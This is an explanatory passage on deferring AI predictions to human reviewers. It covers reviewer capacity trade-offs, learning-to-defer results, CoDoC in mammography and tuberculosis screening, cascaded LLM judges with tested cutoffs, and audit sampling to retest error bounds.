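If a team can record what its reviewers decide, it doesn't need to assume how accurate they are. It can run the complete process on a random sample of queries, count the wrong final answers, whether from the AI or a reviewer, and apply the exact binomial test. With 65 wrong out of 1,000, the upper limit on the system error rate is about 7.9% at 95% confidence. The test treats cases as independent, so the limit would be too low if one tired reviewer handled half the sample.

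### More cases than reviewers

Now suppose the reviewers can take only 150 of the 300 deferred cases each day. The model has drafted answers to all 300, and 120 of those drafts are wrong, with 30 in the higher-scoring half and 90 in the lower-scoring half. Reviewers answer 10% of their cases incorrectly. They review the lower-scoring half in the last row of the table and a random half in every other row.

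| What happens to the other 150 cases | Users answered that day | Wrong answers | Error rate among all answers given | Error rate among answers released without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff review them | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| They wait in a queue | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| The system refuses them | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| The system releases the drafts | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
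| The team lowers the cutoff to accept 850 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

A queue keeps the error bound on accepted answers but grows by 150 cases a day. After 20 days, 3,000 people are waiting, and the reviewers would need another 20 days to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived. Queues are therefore suited to temporary peaks. Refusal also keeps the bound, but its error rate looks better than with full staffing only because 150 people got no answer.

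Releasing the drafts breaks the bound, which covered only answers above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff also breaks it, because the certificate applies only to the old cutoff. This is easier to miss, since the software still has a cutoff and the team still has a certificate. The 150 newly accepted answers have an error rate of 20%, which raises the rate among all accepted answers from 5% to 7.6%.

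The team needs fresh labels to loosen the cutoff, unless the original test already gave a valid limit for the looser one. Chatrath and colleagues likewise require a new held-out test after any change to the policy. Sending the 150 lowest-scoring cases to people each day is worse, because the cutoff then changes with each day's traffic. On a day with many hard questions, the system would release answers that it would normally withhold.

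The 10% human error rate in the last row is probably also too low, because a looser cutoff leaves people with the harder half of the deferred cases.

When there are too few reviewers to check every case, the order of review matters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. The first order put the answers most likely to be wrong at the top. The second ranked answers by that likelihood multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how serious it was. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But the second order selected about 102 errors that reviewers had enough evidence to correct, compared with about 43 for the first.

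The advantage depends on whether reviewers have to correct wrong answers or can simply block them. Park and colleagues gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer that nobody could correct. If blocking is enough, the two review orders are about equally good. The second order also left more of the serious errors unreviewed overall, and in one reported run it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. These results come from a simulation with planted errors and no human reviewers.

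### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the expected loss when a person decides the case, and called the approach *learning to defer*. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved that if mistakes are penalized and human time is not, the best rule is to defer exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model.

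If people are right on 90% of cases of every kind, the best rule is to send them the cases where the model's probability of being right is below 0.9. If their accuracy varies from case to case, the best rule may not be a cutoff on that probability.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma. It is unsure about melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor, who is even worse at them. Suppose there are 100 pigmented lesions, on which the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 98%, and 100 unpigmented ones, on which the model is right 70% and the doctor 55%. Suppose also that the model's score equals its true probability of being right.

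| Policy | Errors on pigmented lesions | Errors on unpigmented lesions | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.8: the doctor takes the unpigmented lesions | 10 | 45 | 27.5% |
| The doctor takes everything | 2 | 45 | 23.5% |
| The model takes everything | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| Each case goes to whoever is more often right | 2 | 30 | 16% |

A cutoff can produce only the first three policies, and the cutoff of 0.8 does worst of all. The best policy defers the cases on which the model is confident and keeps the rest, which is the opposite of what the 0.8 cutoff does.

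However, 30% of the model's answers under the best policy are wrong, so a team that has promised at most 5% errors among accepted answers can't use that policy. Minimising total errors is a different aim from limiting errors among accepted answers. When neither the model nor the doctor is reliable, a further test may be better than either opinion.

To learn such a rule, a team needs records of people's decisions on cases with known answers. It can separately estimate how likely the model and the person are to be right, then compare the estimates. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained one model with an extra "defer" output, and rewarded that output on examples the expert got right. A model with limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong.

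The test used CIFAR-10 photographs and an expert, simulated from real people's labels, who was right about 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the combined system was right on 96.3% of images, and the model handled about half of them. When the system compared separate estimates instead, it was right on 95.1%, slightly worse than the expert alone, and the model handled 79%.

The combination can also have faults that are worse than in either part alone. In another of their experiments, a classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive or hateful more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-alarm rates. The gap was 0.03 for the simulated reviewer and 0.449 for the combined system when it deferred by comparing separate estimates.

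### CoDoC in medical imaging

Hospitals usually can't retrain a diagnostic system they have bought. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed a method called CoDoC that needs only the system's confidence score. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinician are each right at every score, smoothing the estimates because there are few positive cases. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where clinicians do better, which may be a band in the middle of the scale.

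The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months. In the standard British procedure, two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the procedure clears.

| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
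| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, CoDoC cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, although these specificities imply about 21%. The other setting is harder to judge because, among 2,000 women, about 32 of whom have cancer, it would find roughly one more cancer but raise about 20 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as an improvement because their test allowed specificity to fall by up to five percentage points.

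They also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to select people for tuberculosis testing, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three systems but didn't help the two strongest. To find out why, they let the rule use up to ten deferral bands and fitted it to the test data. Even with this advantage, the rule gained almost nothing, so no rule based on those two systems' scores could have made deferral worthwhile.

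All of these results come from replaying old records. The clinicians read ordinary lists of cases, and nobody told them when a case was difficult for an AI. Their accuracy might differ if they saw only the deferred cases.

### A chain of model judges

A system can also defer to a stronger model before it involves a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes this approach for models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below a cutoff, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

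To measure confidence, they prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and average the results. They set the cutoffs by fixed-sequence testing on 500 comparisons with human labels, aiming for 90% confidence in a bound on how often the verdicts disagree with the majority of human annotators. If each judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of the cases it decides, so does the whole chain, as long as the team tests each cutoff on the cases that reach that judge.

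The table shows how many comparisons each method decided and in how many of 1,000 random splits its verdicts reached the target agreement with people.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: decided | Target met | Chat responses, 85% target: decided | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, cutoff equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, loosest cutoff that met the target on the calibration labels | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
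| Chain with tested cutoffs | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The first row shows a hand-set cutoff that treats the model's confidence as a calibrated probability. On chat responses, it almost never met the target. The chain met its targets about as often as intended. Most of its verdicts came from the cheaper models, and GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the verdicts on chat responses. But the chain left 44% of the summary comparisons and 37% of the chat comparisons undecided, and the bound doesn't cover people's decisions on those.

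Escalation also requires a judge that sometimes abstains. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that the two model raters closest to the physicians' ratings never abstained, so abstention did not identify any of their ratings for a physician to check.

### How accurate are people on the cases they receive?

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human opinions on each of a set of chat comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on comparisons that the chain decided, compared with 81.5% on those it left undecided. An individual reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority nearly twice as often on the cases left to people. Preferences have no independent right answer, so this disagreement is not the same as error, but it suggests that cases that are hard for models can also be hard for people.

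A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Suppose reviewers would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong if they handled them all, an error rate of 5%. If 30 of those mistakes are among the 300 deferred cases, their error rate on deferred cases is 10%. If all 50 are, it is about 17%. The rate can also be lower than 5%, because reviewers may be able to phone the customer or look at records the model never had. A team therefore has to measure the error rate on deferred cases.

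Having more than one person review each case can help. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared the decisions of trained online content reviewers with labels settled by experts. Taking the majority decision of three reviewers instead of one raised F1 by 3.4 percentage points in one policy area and 2.7 in another. But if every case needs three reviews, the team with 150 reviews a day could handle only 50 cases.

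What reviewers see on the screen can also affect their judgement. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe in *Calibrating Reliance* how some clinicians rely too much on an AI's second opinion and others too little. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI, lists over-reliance and anchoring on an early opinion among the problems that designers of such systems should consider. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a deferral system for liver disease that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. It also warns that showing radiologists the AI's result can bias them without their noticing.

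Over-reliance is especially harmful on deferred cases because the drafts are often wrong. Suppose reviewers get 10% of cases wrong when they work alone, but when given a draft, they approve it without checking in a fifth of cases, chosen more or less at random. If 40% of the drafts are wrong, the human error rate becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, and the system error rate in the first example rises from 6.5% to 8.3%.

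A low score next to the draft might make reviewers more careful, but it might also lead them to reject correct drafts, which make up 60% of the deferred drafts in this example. Neither CoDoC's replayed records nor the assumed accuracy in Chatrath and colleagues' study can show how the score affects reviewers. A team can test this on its own staff by hiding the draft, the score or both from a random half of the reviewers and comparing error rates on the same cases.

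### Turning reviews into calibration labels

If the reviewer records whether the model's original draft was right, each review can also produce a label for retesting the cutoff. But deferred drafts alone are a biased sample, because the system chose them for their low scores. In the running example, 40% of them are wrong, compared with 15.5% of all 1,000 drafts. They also include none of the mistakes that pass the cutoff, which are the only ones the bound on accepted answers applies to.

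*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns how accurate a language model is at each confidence level, but gets labels only for the cases it defers, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. If the system always answers at a given confidence level, it learns nothing about the model's accuracy there, so it has to send some confident answers to people as well.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted answers, which is enough to retest the current cutoff. If the true error rate is half the 5% target, the retest needs roughly 210 labels. A team that uses 15 of its 150 daily reviews for audits would collect that many in two weeks, and it can use the same audits to monitor for shift.

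Estimating the error rate at a looser cutoff requires labels for both accepted and deferred answers. Suppose a team has audited 100 of the 700 accepted answers and found 5 wrong. It has also reviewed all 300 deferrals and is considering accepting the 150 with the highest scores, 30 of which are wrong. Each audited answer represents seven accepted answers, so the estimate is 35 + 30 = 65 errors in 850 answers, or 7.6%. Pooling the labels without this weighting gives 35 errors in 250 answers, or 14%, which is far too high because the team checked every deferral but only one in seven accepted answers.

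The team can get an exact test by discarding labels at random instead of weighting them, as it can when the mix of questions changes. If it keeps each of the 150 reviewed deferrals with probability 1/7, about 121 labels remain in total, and it can use them to test a looser cutoff that it fixed beforehand.

This works only if every deferral had a known chance of review. If reviewers start with the most suspicious cases and never reach the rest, no weighting can recover the missing labels, so a team with a backlog should reserve some reviews for randomly chosen deferrals. Mixing the audited answers into the ordinary queue unmarked also helps, because reviewers who know that an answer has already passed the check may look at it less closely, and any mistakes they miss would make the new bound too low.
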